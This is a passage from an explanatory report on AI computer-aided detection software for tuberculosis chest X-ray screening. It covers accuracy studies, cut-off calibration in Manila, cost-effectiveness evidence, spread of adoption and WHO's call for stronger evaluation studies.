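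A smaller South African study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, followed 483 people who lived with someone with drug-resistant TB. Three leading products had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91, but only 23 people had TB at the start, so the differences between products mean little. Some apparent false alarms were probably correct. Of the people who scored above the recommended cut-off but had a negative routine sputum test, more than 30% were found to have TB through more thorough testing or during the following years.

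These studies are much easier to run than trials of mammogram readers. A sputum test gives a result within days or weeks, whereas interval cancers take years to appear. Researchers can also build one collection of X-rays with known results and run every product on it, including new versions. Fewer than 800 people were enough to compare 12 products. But like tests on stored mammograms, these studies don't show whether using the products reduces deaths.

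Local adjustment is still necessary. Min (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describes a project in Manila that screened 14,739 people and found 633 TB cases. Staff first set the cut-off at 25, which would have sent as many people for sputum tests as the local radiologists did. They raised it to 28 after two weeks and to 32 after another eight months. The last change reduced referrals from 32.6% of people to less than 25%, while the share found to have TB fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, or 7 fewer cases per 1,000 people screened. Some of the fall may reflect a change in who attended, but the project could not count the cases it missed because people below the cut-off did not get a sputum test. The decision about how many tests to pay for therefore also affected how many cases were missed. Scott (2025) notes that the right cut-off for screening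 whole communities, where TB is less common than in clinics, remains unclear.

Evidence about cost is thinner than evidence about accuracy. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation guide of computer aided detection (CAD) technology* gives buyers technical specifications, criteria for choosing a product and help with budgeting. In *Computer-aided detection or artificial intelligence for chest X-ray*, Malaysia's Ministry of Health compared the cost-effectiveness of the software with that of radiologists, using Malaysian costs and published accuracy figures. Independent evaluations let a country build an economic model like this without first running its own trial. *Bridging the analog divide* (2026) found that Genki, which WHO had recently added to its recommended products, read X-rays more accurately than local human readers, but the paper still calls for studies of what the software costs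 and how well it works in practice.

The software is now widely used. Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world's deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026) cites a March 2026 statement by Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, that more than 22 of the countries the fund supports were using AI to screen for TB. Public money still pays for development and testing. In *From AI-powered X-ray analysis to rapid blood tests* (2026), Global Health EDCTP3, an EU-backed partnership, announces more than €10 million for a group of TB projects, one of which involves AI analysis of X-rays.

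Even here, the evidence lags behind the software. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of successive versions of one WHO-recommended product, using X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City. The company had regularly released versions that were supposed to be better. In October 2026, WHO published its first guidance on how researchers should produce evidence for new TB tests of all kinds. According to *WHO says weak studies holding back new TB tests* (Maya, 2026), WHO considered many existing studies too weak, incomplete and inconsistent to guide policy.
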